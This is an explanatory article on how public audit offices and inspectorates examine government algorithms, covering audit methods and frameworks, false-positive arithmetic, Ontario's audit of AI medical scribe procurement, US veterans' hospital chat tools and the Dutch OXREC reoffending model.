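# What public auditors have found when they audit AI systems in use by government

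## How public auditors work and how they examine an algorithm

Public auditors examine how a government spends money and runs its programmes, but take no part in running them. Nearly every country has a national audit office, and many provinces and large cities have their own. Since about 2020, these offices and some related oversight bodies have also been examining algorithms and AI systems. Governments use such systems to flag possible benefit fraud, estimate whether an offender will reoffend, decide claims and write up medical notes. In this work, "AI" loosely covers fixed scoring formulas that a clerk could work out by hand, statistical models that learn from past cases and, lately, language models of the kind behind chatbots.

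Public auditors usually examine a system after others have checked it. A procurement team has scored the bids, a researcher has run a validation study (a test of the model's predictions against known outcomes), or a steering committee has signed off on the system. Such checks are generally called prior approval. Auditors who examine a system already in use are therefore also testing its prior approval.

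The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning. The term can refer to anything from an organisation's assessment of itself to a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data. Public audits are at the rigorous end of that range, mainly because the law backs them.

### Audit offices and other oversight bodies

An audit office is a public body, independent of the government, that examines public spending and administration and reports to a legislature or council. National audit offices are known internationally as "supreme audit institutions", or SAIs. According to *Auditing*, an encyclopedia entry on constitutional law (Mersel and Rabin, 2023), officials must follow the law and account for what they do because they hold considerable power in the public's name. Under the criteria in SIGMA's *Adequacy of the SAI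 mandate and alignment with International Standards*, a proper legal mandate lets the office carry out financial audits (are the accounts correct?), compliance audits (did the body follow the rules?) and performance audits (is the programme well run, and does it achieve its aims?). The office must also publish its reports, with narrow exceptions such as data protection.

Unlike academics and journalists, audit offices have a legal right to see the records of the bodies they examine. In the UK, the National Audit Act 1983 gives the head of the National Audit Office access to any document reasonably needed for a performance audit, and a right to explanations from whoever holds it. The right covers documents that the examined body holds or controls, so it may not cover source code that a supplier keeps to itself. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, may inspect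 the records of federal agencies and can go to court if an agency refuses.

Inspectors general work inside the government departments they examine. US federal inspectors general have a statutory right to their agency's records and can subpoena documents from companies, which makes it easier to get information from vendors. They report to both the head of the agency and Congress. Inspectorates, which are common in Europe, oversee a field such as schools or prisons. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, for example, belongs to the justice ministry, and its reports reach parliament through the minister. Dutch administrative law lets supervisory officials demand information and inspect records. Inspectors general and inspectorates are less formally independent than audit offices, though they may know the field better.

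An ombudsman's investigation starts with a complaint. The UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman can compel witnesses and documents much as a High Court judge can, and reports to Parliament, but can only recommend a remedy. A regulator enforces a particular law on everyone it covers, often including government bodies. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a national data protection authority can enter premises, demand data and ban an organisation from processing it. No audit office has the power to stop a system in this way. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, has suggested that regulators could also support private auditors by making sure that they get enough access and that somebody acts on the harms they find.

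An auditor's independence depends only partly on formal rules. The OECD's *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions* gives equal weight to how legislatures, ministries and the press behave towards the auditor. An audit report has little effect if no parliamentary committee takes it up.

### The steps of a performance audit

Most of the work on algorithms is performance audit, which traditionally judges economy, efficiency and effectiveness, as Campos Lacoba (2026), in *Innovative Approaches in Performance Auditing*, describes. One early case shows the whole sequence: the audit that the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reports. (The Court is the Dutch national audit office. Despite the name, it does not try cases.)

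Auditors first choose a subject, and they can cover only a few. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2025*, its annual activity report, lists ten performance audits and two other studies for the whole of central government. The Court of Audit took up algorithms as a subject in early 2020. Members of parliament had been raising concerns about discrimination, and in February a court in The Hague ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, a fraud detection system, because it infringed privacy rights.

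Next, auditors set the audit criteria, the standards against which they judge what they find. They do this before the work starts so that nobody can accuse them of inventing a rule to fit their findings. This was the hard part for algorithms, because Dutch ministries had general rules on privacy and information security but none specific to algorithms, and they did not share a definition of "algorithm". The Court brought thirty experts together for a day to agree on terms and then wrote its own criteria. Officials at three ministries objected that generic standards could not work for such different systems. The Court tested its criteria on a decision tree for checking applications, a system for detecting unusual objects and a facial recognition gate, and concluded that generic standards could work because the risks were fairly similar.

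Then the auditors gather evidence. The Court asked every ministry for its most important predictive algorithms (which forecast something) and prescriptive algorithms (which indicate what to do), and received 86 in total. Almost no ministry had a central list of its algorithms, and several told the auditors that the audit was the first step towards a realistic picture of them.

Under the US government's auditing standards, a finding has four elements: the criterion, the condition the auditor found, its cause and its effect. A Dutch finding illustrates them. The criterion was that an algorithm's owner can prove control over matters such as who has access to the system. The condition was that two of the three owners could not prove it. The auditors saw two causes: outside companies ran the systems, and the organisations had not worked out their own standards in enough detail for the algorithm.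 The effect was a risk that nobody could show to be under control. The Court did not find that anyone had tampered with anything, only that the owners could not rule it out. Many audit findings on algorithms are of this kind, and readers easily mistake them for proof of harm.

Auditors make recommendations based on their findings, and the audited body replies in writing. This puts on record which recommendations the government accepts. In the Dutch case, the State Secretary for the Interior replied, and the Court added an afterword and sent the audit and the reply to parliament in January 2021.

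The last step is follow-up. The UK's National Audit Office keeps a public tracker of every recommendation since April 2019. The results of follow-up are often disappointing, because audit offices cannot force anyone to act. In December 2023 GAO recommended that the US Department of Veterans Affairs correct its inventory of AI uses. The department had not done so by September 2025, according to *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), a GAO director's testimony to Congress. Over roughly the same period, the number of AI uses the department reported rose from 40 to 229.

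At each of these steps, auditors aim for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. They reach it by collecting enough good evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely. Harris gives GAO's standard wording, "sufficient, appropriate evidence to provide a reasonable basis" for findings and conclusions. "Sufficient" refers to the amount of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality and relevance. The assurance covers only the questions the auditors chose to examine. If they checked only passwords and paperwork and found both in order, they still don't know whether the model discriminates.

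### Three sets of criteria for algorithms

Three documents from the early 2020s gave auditors guidance on examining algorithms. The Dutch framework came out of the audit just described and has five perspectives. Under governance and accountability, an auditor checks who is responsible for what, whether the agency manages the algorithm throughout its life, and what it has agreed with suppliers about liability. Under model and data, the auditor checks the quality of the data, possible bias in it, and whether anyone tests the output. The privacy requirements come mostly from the GDPR. "IT general controls" are the basic controls any computer system needs, such as access rights, logs and back-ups. Ethics, the fifth perspective, is considered as part of the other four.

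Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, say that the part on model and data was the hardest to write because it contained most of what was new. For ethics, they linked the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI to concrete risks under the framework's other headings, because they found that people usually discuss ethics in the abstract. They also recommend mixed teams of auditors, since algorithms are rarely separate from the IT processes around them.

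GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is longer and more procedural. It has 31 key practices under four principles: nine for governance, eight for data, nine for performance and five for monitoring. Each practice comes with questions and with instructions on what to collect, what to review and whom to interview. To check that training data are reliable, for instance, an auditor obtains the agency's assessment and runs statistical tests on a sample of the data to see whether the assessment is correct. The performance practices require precise, reproducible measures of success, a search for bias in the results, and procedures for human supervision. The monitoring practices require the agency to decide how much change over time it will tolerate in the data or the model's behaviour ("drift"), and under what conditions it may extend the system to new uses.

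The third document is a white paper on auditing machine learning, the kind of AI that derives its rules from data. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote it together. *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, describes it as the first internationally agreed paper of its kind. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Beckstrom of the Norwegian office, begins with questions familiar to any project auditor, such as whether the agency had a clear goal and whether anyone can maintain the model once the consultants leave. It then turns to technical checks. Auditors should check that the developers did not test the model on the data they used to build it, which would make its results look better than they are, and whether the model treats different groups alike. They can also train other models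 on the same task to see whether the agency had good reason to choose the one it did.

The partners differ a little on how much expertise this takes. Beckstrom thinks auditors may not need highly specialised knowledge if the agency has documented its model well. The UK's National Audit Office wants auditors to understand common coding languages and have a basic grasp of cloud services. Both can be right, since reading the documentation and rebuilding the model are very different jobs. The UK office also warns that developers who concentrate on optimising a numerical score can neglect legality, transparency and fairness. It adds that if the people who will own the model do not tell the developers what they need, the model can raise costs and slow down routine tasks.

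The white paper has had the most visible update. The five audit offices that wrote it, now joined by Brazil's, have produced a new catalogue and a helper tool, which the National Audit Office presents as a playbook for the whole life of an AI system, including governance, data, evaluation before launch, control of later changes and monitoring in live use. One stated aim is to help public bodies avoid surprises when they are audited. The Dutch framework has been in steady use. The Netherlands Court of Audit reprinted it in a 2022 audit of nine algorithms, six of which did not meet its requirements, and by early 2025 the Court was examining three algorithms a year in its annual audit, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025). The Dutch government has a separate framework for its agencies and planned to add the requirements of the EU's AI Act to it by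 early 2025. GAO's four principles have not changed since 2021. Harris presented them to Congress in September 2025 as guidance for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images.

That last use goes beyond what the original documents were written to cover, though perhaps reasonably. All three predate the public release of generative AI tools in late 2022. The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded in 2021 that algorithms were not a black box to an auditor, but the ministries had sent it mostly simple ones, and it classed no more than a tenth of them as sophisticated.

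INTOSAI, the international body of audit offices, does not appear to have issued guidance on auditing government AI in 2025 or 2026. The AI theme at its 2025 congress was auditors' own use of the technology, according to Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing*. The 2026–28 plan of its working group on IT audit puts cybersecurity and remote audits first, according to Outlook Business' *INTOSAI Adopts Cybersecurity, Remote Audits Work Plan for 2026-28*. IDI, INTOSAI's development arm, invites audit offices to build AI tools for their own work in its *AI and Tech in Audit Challenge 2026 Announcement* (2026), although an earlier IDI programme, which ended in 2025, also covered auditing the technology that governments use. The regional groups have done more. In March 2026, twelve European offices finished a parallel audit of their governments' readiness for AI, according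 to SAI Israel (2026), which coordinated it.

### Kinds of evidence, from interviews to recomputation

Auditors use criteria to decide what to check. The value of a check depends on the evidence, and some kinds of evidence show more directly than others how the system works in operation.

Interviews are the least direct method. They need few resources and show who thinks they are in charge, but they establish only what people believe. In the Dutch test, officials assumed that the outside companies running their algorithms had proper IT controls. When the Court asked for proof, the officials could not provide it, or not at short notice.

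Documents are stronger evidence. A contract, a privacy assessment or a test report shows that someone did a piece of work and put their name to it, but it may be out of date or describe a design that the programmers later changed. Some documents are only self-attestation, a vendor's or agency's own statement that it meets a requirement, which somebody accepted without evidence.

The agency's own statistics, such as the share of fraud flags that led to a repayment, give an auditor some information about results, but they reflect the agency's choice of what to count. An auditor who has the case files or logs of individual decisions can do a new count and compare groups of people. The usual obstacle to these comparisons is that agencies often hold no data on ethnicity. One participant in the expert forum behind GAO's framework suggested estimating it from surnames and addresses.

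Auditors can read the code to see what the system will do with a given input, including things the documents leave out. They can also find implementation errors, which make the running software differ from the model as designed and tested. Suppliers may resist handing over the code. GAO lists commercial secrecy and complexity as reasons a system can be opaque to auditors, and participants in its forum thought agencies should give outside assessors a copy of the code.

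Recomputation is the most direct method. The auditor runs the model on real or test cases, or rebuilds it from its specification, and compares the results with the live system's output. This can reveal errors that interviews would miss because nobody at the agency suspected them. It requires data, computing skill and time, and it works only if the developers kept records detailed enough for someone else to repeat their steps.

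More direct evidence is useful only if it bears on the question the auditor is asking. One of the three algorithms in the Dutch test flags a problem with an application without explaining why, because the agency wants its staff to make their own checks. An auditor who recomputed every flag perfectly would still not know whether staff make those checks, and would learn more about that from the case files than from the code.

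### False positives and rare events

Many of the systems auditors examine give each case a risk score, which estimates the chance of an event such as fraud, and flag the cases that score above a threshold. A false positive is a flagged case in which the event does not occur, such as an honest claimant whom the model marks as a possible fraudster. False positives can outnumber correct flags even when the model is fairly good, as an invented example shows.

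Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit and 20 of them are cheating. The model flags 80% of the cheats and 10% of the honest claimants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 898 people out of 1,000, or roughly 90%. Yet of the 114 people it flags, 98 are honest, which is 86%. The reason is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event is present. Honest claimants outnumber cheats by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them yields more people than a high success rate among the cheats. If $p$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of cheats the model catches and $f$ the share of honest people it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

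$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.02$, 14% of the flags are correct. If the base rate were 20% and the model stayed the same, two thirds would be correct. At a base rate of 2%, false positives would have to fall from 98 to 16 for half of the flags to be correct.

An agency can accurately describe the same table in a very different way. A random check of claimants would find fraud 2% of the time and a check of flagged claimants finds it 14% of the time, so the model makes investigators seven times as productive. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends largely on what happens to the people flagged, since a stopped payment is more serious than a phone call. Agencies often point to human review, which requires a person to check the system's output before it takes effect. But the Netherlands Court of Audit lists as a risk that the algorithm's recommendation may sway the official.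 An official who assumes that most flags are correct will be wrong about most of the people in the first column.

In practice, agencies seldom know all four numbers in the table. They investigate the people they flag, so they learn the 16 and the 98, but the 4 and the 882 stay unknown unless they also investigate a random sample of everyone else. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, considered random samples important enough to name in a chapter title, alongside profiling systems, in its *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024).

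The totals can also hide how errors are distributed among groups. If 200 of the 980 honest claimants live in one district and receive half of the 98 false flags, an honest claimant there has about a one in four chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with one in sixteen elsewhere. Errors can follow ethnic lines even if the model doesn't use ethnicity, because it may use a proxy variable, an input such as neighbourhood that is correlated with ethnicity. An auditor will see the pattern only by counting false positives separately for each group.

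## AI note-taking software for doctors in Ontario

An AI scribe is software that records a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. It transcribes the speech, and a language model then writes a structured note from the transcript. Scribes also produce referrals and instructions for patients, according to *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 2026). The doctor should read the draft, correct it and move it into the patient's record. The speech recognition may transcribe a drug name incorrectly, and the language model may leave something out or add something that nobody said (a "hallucination").

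The Canadian province of Ontario began promoting AI note-taking software, known as scribes, to its doctors in 2024 to reduce paperwork. Roughly 5,000 physicians use one, according to a figure from the health minister's office cited in Giancola and Vescera's *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news*. The province's audit office examined how the government had chosen the products, as part of a performance audit of AI across the provincial government that ran from January to November 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario published the results in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* on 12 May 2026. The scribes got most of the attention, but the report also covers the province's AI strategy and civil servants' use of chatbots. Staff had visited about 400 AI websites in five months, 244 of which a Microsoft security tool rated as unsafe,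 and 3% of staff had taken the government's AI course.

### Approval in two stages

Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, ran the approval with the Ministry of Health, the agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. They wanted to create a "vendor of record" list of prequalified suppliers so that clinics would not have to vet products themselves. Doctors can still buy scribes that are not on it. The arrangement took effect on 27 April 2025, according to *Tender-20123*, Supply Ontario's page for buyers. When the list of 20 products opened to doctors that June, Canadian Healthcare Network's *Ontario clinicians get help navigating AI scribes with new government-vetted vendor list* (2025) described them as vetted for quality, privacy and ease of use.

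Doctors had little else to rely on. A participant at a June 2026 meeting, summarised in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), pointed out that scribes generally fall outside Canada's rules for medical devices. In April 2025, England's health service told hospitals and doctors to use only scribes registered as medical devices, though in the lowest-risk class.

The first stage of the approval was self-attestation. Vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes, and those that declared it went through. In the second stage, evaluators scored each bid out of 530 points, and a bidder needed 371 points (70%) to get onto the list. The Auditor General of Ontario published the breakdown:

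| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
| Security controls, including outside reports and risk assessments | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format (templates, languages, several speakers) | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
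| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Supply Ontario set no minimum score for any single criterion. Of the 530 points available, accuracy was worth 20, bias 10 and all the security criteria together 93, so a bidder could score zero on all of these and still get 407 points, 36 more than the 371 it needed. Presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, so a bidder with no points for local headquarters, ownership, partnerships or experience needed full marks on everything else. Signing Supply Ontario's standard contract without changes was worth 53 points, compared with 30 for accuracy and bias together.

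The 407 is a worst case, and the auditors do not report that any vendor was approved with zeros. But the accuracy test had almost no bearing on whether a typical approved vendor passed. The average one scored 405 points, 12 of them for accuracy, and would still have passed with 393 if it had lost all 12.

### The accuracy test

Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments. The bidders ran the recordings through their own systems offline and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then assessed whether the notes were accurate and complete.

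The auditors read the evaluators' comments and found errors in the notes from all 20 approved vendors' systems. Nine systems invented content. Some notes suggested blood tests or a therapy referral that nobody in the recording had mentioned, and others stated "no masses found" when the subject had never come up. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. The chart in the Auditor General of Ontario's report shows only the six, and the C.D. Howe Institute's summary gives the same figure as 30%, so anyone who sees only those figures will underestimate how common omissions were.

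These figures count vendors, so they aren't error rates. The test produced about 40 notes, from two recordings and 20 vendors. The fact that twelve systems got a drug wrong doesn't mean that scribes get 60% of prescriptions wrong. Every system had the same audio, so a single unclear drug name could account for most of the twelve. Supply Ontario did not ask for a live demonstration, so vendors could also have run each recording several times and sent in the best result, which would have made their software look more accurate than it is. The figures cover only the vendors that passed, so they don't show whether the rejected bidders' notes were worse.

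The auditors found the errors in the procurement file. They reviewed documents and interviewed officials, but do not report running a scribe, visiting a clinic or comparing a real patient's notes with the appointment. This was enough for an important finding on accuracy because the evaluators had already recorded the errors. The scoring rules then gave those errors almost no weight. The auditors' own nine criteria cover strategy, governance, security, privacy, staffing and training, and none mentions whether an AI system's output is correct.

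### Claims that nobody checked

Bidders had to supply security documents or give a date by which they would. The most useful are independent assessments, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which is an auditor's examination of whether a company's controls are well designed and work as intended, or certification to the international security standard ISO 27001. The Auditor General of Ontario found that 11 of the 20 approved vendors had submitted no such report or certificate. Five had submitted neither a threat risk assessment, which looks for weaknesses in a system's security, nor a privacy impact assessment. Supply Ontario had accepted declarations from all 20 vendors that they kept the necessary documents.

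Even when vendors submitted a SOC 2 report, the evaluators checked only whether it was on time and whether it noted any exceptions, not whether it covered risks particular to AI. They had only the vendors' word that patient data was stored in Canada. They asked vendors to describe their processes for addressing bias but not to provide test results, although a scribe that handles some accents poorly could produce worse notes for whole groups of patients.

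On its page for buyers, Supply Ontario states that vendors had to provide at least one recognised security certification. The audit found that more than half of the original 20 were accepted without one. Both may be right if vendors could qualify by promising to provide a certification later, but a doctor reading the page would be unlikely to guess that so many had not yet provided one. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use scribes and research health technology, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that the press concentrated on the wrong finding, because the reliance on vendors' unverified claims matters more than the hallucinations.

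Later reporting by Giancola and Vescera supports them. Simply by searching public registers, the journalists found that one approved vendor's website carried glowing testimonials from two doctors who were not in any Canadian register of physicians. The same headshots appeared elsewhere online under other names. The company did not answer their questions. These findings do not show that its software writes bad notes or has weak security.

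Unapproved tools carry risks too. In September 2024, before the list existed, a former hospital employee's unapproved AI transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The incident is a reason to have a list of approved products, provided someone vets them.

The auditors found a similar reliance on a vendor in Ontario's Document Verification Service, which uses facial recognition to confirm people's identities before they use government services online. The government's AI directive calls for testing on representative data. The vendor's 2022 test covered 214 people, a group described in the test report as "too small" and not diverse enough. A second test, in 2023, of whether a fake face could fool the system included only people aged 18–30 and 51–70. The ministry in charge did not challenge either report and had no plan for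 better tests.

An invented example shows why 214 people are too few. Suppose 5% of them, or 11 people, belonged to a minority group, and the system rejected one in five people from that group on average. The test would still have had about a one in twelve chance of showing no rejections among those 11 people. The ministry replied to the Auditor General of Ontario that it had since planned a phased launch with more diverse testing and an in-person alternative. The auditors have not yet verified this.

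### The replies of the minister and Supply Ontario

CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments 'hallucinated' in testing* (2026) reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that doctors make the final decisions, that the hallucinations arose in testing and not in real use, and that scribes save doctors about five hours of clerical work a week. In 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026), Crawford goes further and says practitioners will "always" review the notes before a decision.

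OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to review the notes, but the auditors found that doctors did not have to confirm that they had, because the software did not need a sign-off step to be approved. So "always" describes what doctors are told to do, and there is no record of how often they do it. Crawford is right that the errors arose only in testing, but the auditors did not look at real use.

Many doctors agree with the minister. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, says that physicians remain responsible for the accuracy of their notes, as they were with dictation. Reviewing the notes does catch some errors. Nihal Haque, another doctor in the article, corrected one note that said a patient from Iran was from Iraq and another that recorded two drinks a week as abstinence.

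Omissions were the most common error in Ontario's test, and they are harder to catch than invented sentences. A doctor reading the note can see an invented sentence and delete it. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that to spot an omission, the doctor has to remember the appointment well enough to know what should be there, which brings back part of the work the scribe was meant to save.

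The auditors made five recommendations to Supply Ontario, which accepted four and half of the fifth. It refused to give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight in the scoring, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. But vendors passed the mandatory stage by declaring that they met its criteria, without having to prove that their products were safe and accurate. If they had proved this, it would have made sense to award the remaining points for price and local presence.

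The refusal may matter less than it seems, because Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future. A minimum score for accuracy would rule out the 407-point bidder however the criteria were weighted. However, the reply in the Auditor General of Ontario's report describes these minimums as a way to emphasise security and privacy, and does not mention accuracy or bias.

Supply Ontario also accepted some of the other recommendations without firmly committing to them. It agreed to require live demonstrations but then wrote that it would "consider" them. It agreed to make vendors build in a sign-off step but promised only to look into whether this is feasible. Its firmest commitments were to require bias test results in future AI procurements and to obtain SOC 2 reports every year, which it had already written into all current scribe contracts.

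### Error rates of scribes in clinics

Li also objected that the tests took place in 2024 and that the models have improved a great deal since. The tests did predate the list, which took effect in April 2025, so the age of the results is a limitation. More recent studies would be needed to show whether scribes on sale now still make such errors.

*One note in three* (August 2026) is the closest evidence on whether better models have solved the problem of inaccurate notes. It audited three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations, mostly recorded or scripted British and American appointments, which yielded 565 notes. The researchers gathered 13,678 possible errors, filtered them for importance and had two AI models from different families try to refute those that remained, which left 618. At least one of these errors appeared in 31% of the notes, give or take about four percentage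 points. They were concentrated in medication and allergy details and in invented facts about the patient's identity. Some notes from telephone consultations presented what the patient had said as the findings of a physical examination. AI models did the checking, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but a rate near 31% makes it unlikely that better models have solved the problem.

Other published rates look much lower, partly because they measure something else. In an evaluation that *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* cites, clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 sentences of generated text and found per-sentence rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions. If a note has 20 sentences and hallucinations fall at random, about a quarter of notes would contain at least one. Methods also differ between audits. Omissions make up 54–86% of all errors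 in the other audits that *One note in three* reviews, but 23% in its own count.

Studies in working clinics mostly rely on doctors to check their own notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and rated 356 of them, under 5%, for errors and possible harm. The providers in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also audited a selection of their own notes. They found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent and considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined every note. A doctor who overlooks an omission when signing a note will probably overlook it again when rating it, which is a weakness of this method.

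*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an outside test of six primary-care scribes, found omissions in every product's notes but still rated them all good or excellent.

AI scribes have also gotten drug names wrong in clinical use, as they did in Ontario's test. In a Dutch-language cardiology clinic, a scribe transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol as a remark that the patient reported no fun. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives these examples but no error rate, and reports that documentation time fell by about 30%. A wrong but plausible drug name is more dangerous because it is harder to spot than absurd errors like these.

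The C.D. Howe Institute reports that in an independent evaluation of a national AI scribe programme, about 90% of clinicians called the software valuable to their practice and roughly three quarters said it saved them time. These figures describe the clinicians' experience and are little evidence of whether the notes are accurate. Pettigrew and Longhurst, who want patients to refuse scribes, object that saving time is not the same as improving access to care. The evaluation gives them some support, since only about a fifth of the clinicians who saved time used it to see or take on more patients.

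### Changes since the audit

On 15 January 2026, two months after the auditors' fieldwork ended and four months before their report came out, Supply Ontario (2026) invited new vendors to apply to join the list. In its notice, it asked for "systems, scale, and capacity" and did not mention any change in how it would score bids. Vendors already on the list could not apply and so did not have to qualify again. By July 2026 the list had grown to 29 vendors. France Gélinas, the opposition's health critic, told Giancola and Vescera that the process should start over, with every approved vendor applying again.

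The national programme shows that stricter checks are practical. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded non-profit, offered up to 10,000 primary-care clinicians a free one-year licence for a scribe from its own list of qualified vendors. Infoway drew on Ontario's early work, but its advisers also took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. More than 10,000 providers registered within two weeks, so the extra steps evidently did not deter clinicians.

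According to Santis Health (2026), the province opened bidding on 15 July 2026 for a single medical-record system for primary care, again using a vendor-of-record list and involving Supply Ontario. This larger purchase will show whether Supply Ontario has changed its methods. Raza and Spithoff had called for the lessons of the scribe audit to be applied before that procurement began. The Auditor General of Ontario will first check on the recommendations in 2028, two years after the report. By then, the original three-year scribe arrangement will have expired unless Supply Ontario extends it.

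### Chat tools in US veterans' hospitals

The health service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had a different problem from Ontario's. It treated the purpose-built AI note-taking tool it was piloting as "high-impact", which under federal rules means testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. But it also gave staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information, and neither had any of these safeguards.

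The department's inspector general began a review in October 2025 and issued a warning before finishing it. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short memorandum dated 15 January, said that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The people rolling out the chat tools had not coordinated with the department's patient safety centre.

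VA OIG published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June. The inspectors looked at 135 prompts (written instructions for the chat tools) that staff had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing notes. Staff were using the chat tools for much the same job as the scribe, without the scribe's safeguards. VA leaders compared the tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine points to existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record.

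They also searched the VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and nothing marked the records that AI had helped to write. Staff could easily report an error without anyone connecting it to the software. Ontario's health ministry has similarly stated that it knows of no reports of patients harmed by scribes, which is reassuring only if people would recognise such a case.

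Like the Ontario auditors, the inspectors worked from interviews and documents and did not test the tools themselves. The error rates in their report come from published research. In response to their early memorandum, and before the full report was out, the VA gave its patient safety centre a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and the centre began planning an AI category for error reports. The health service then accepted two of the three final recommendations outright. The other, which it accepted in principle, was to define which clinical uses of the chat tools are allowed. The service aims to carry out all three by April 2027.

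## Reoffending scores in the Dutch probation service

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges about people suspected or convicted of crimes. Its reports estimate how likely someone is to offend again and recommend conditions that could lower the risk, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. Since 2018, probation officers have used the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OXREC) to help estimate this risk. OXREC is a statistical model that researchers fitted to the records of past prisoners. Anyone with the published weights could work out a score on a pocket calculator.

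On 12 February 2026 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), its first investigation of algorithms. The inspectorate is part of the justice ministry, not an audit office, and the ministry also answers to parliament for the probation service. But its inspectors examined the software more closely than the reviewers in Ontario and at the VA, who relied on interviews and documents. They read the program code, compared it with the published model and found that every probability OXREC had calculated since its introduction was wrong.

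The inspectors worked from January to October 2025 and used their own criteria, which largely overlap with the Netherlands Court of Audit's framework. They listed seven algorithms in use at the three organisations that make up the probation service. They looked closely at the four that estimate the risk of reoffending: OXREC and three scoring lists for men suspected or convicted of sex offences.

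### How OXREC produces a score

A probation officer first gathers information about a person's life, including housing, money, friends and attitude, then fills in OXREC's thirteen inputs. These are sex, age, length of detention, whether the offence was violent, earlier violent convictions, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems.

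Each answer has a fixed weight. The software adds up the weights and uses a formula to turn the total into the probability that the person will reoffend within one year and within two. It does this once for any offence ("general reoffending") and once for violent offences. In the version for violent offences, being a woman takes 1.364 off the total and misusing drugs adds 0.4117.

The probability also determines a risk band. For general reoffending, below 30% is low, 30–50% is medium and above 50% is high. For violent reoffending, the limits are 10% and 30%.

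Officers used OXREC about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and the result automatically went into their reports. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention an OXREC score, but Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings. A note to the responsible minister, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), acknowledges that probation advice can influence whether suspects stay in custody before trial and what sentence they receive.

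### Area under the curve and calibration

Validation studies of models like OXREC usually report two measures.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the model ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. At 0.5 the model is no better than a coin toss, and at 1 every reoffender scores higher than every non-reoffender. The inspectors call an AUC of 0.6–0.7 "limited" and 0.7–0.8 "reasonable".

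Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual reoffending rates. If 100 people each have a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 of them should reoffend. If only 10 do, the model overstates the risk. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, since halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged. Calibration matters a great deal for OXREC because its bands start at fixed percentages.

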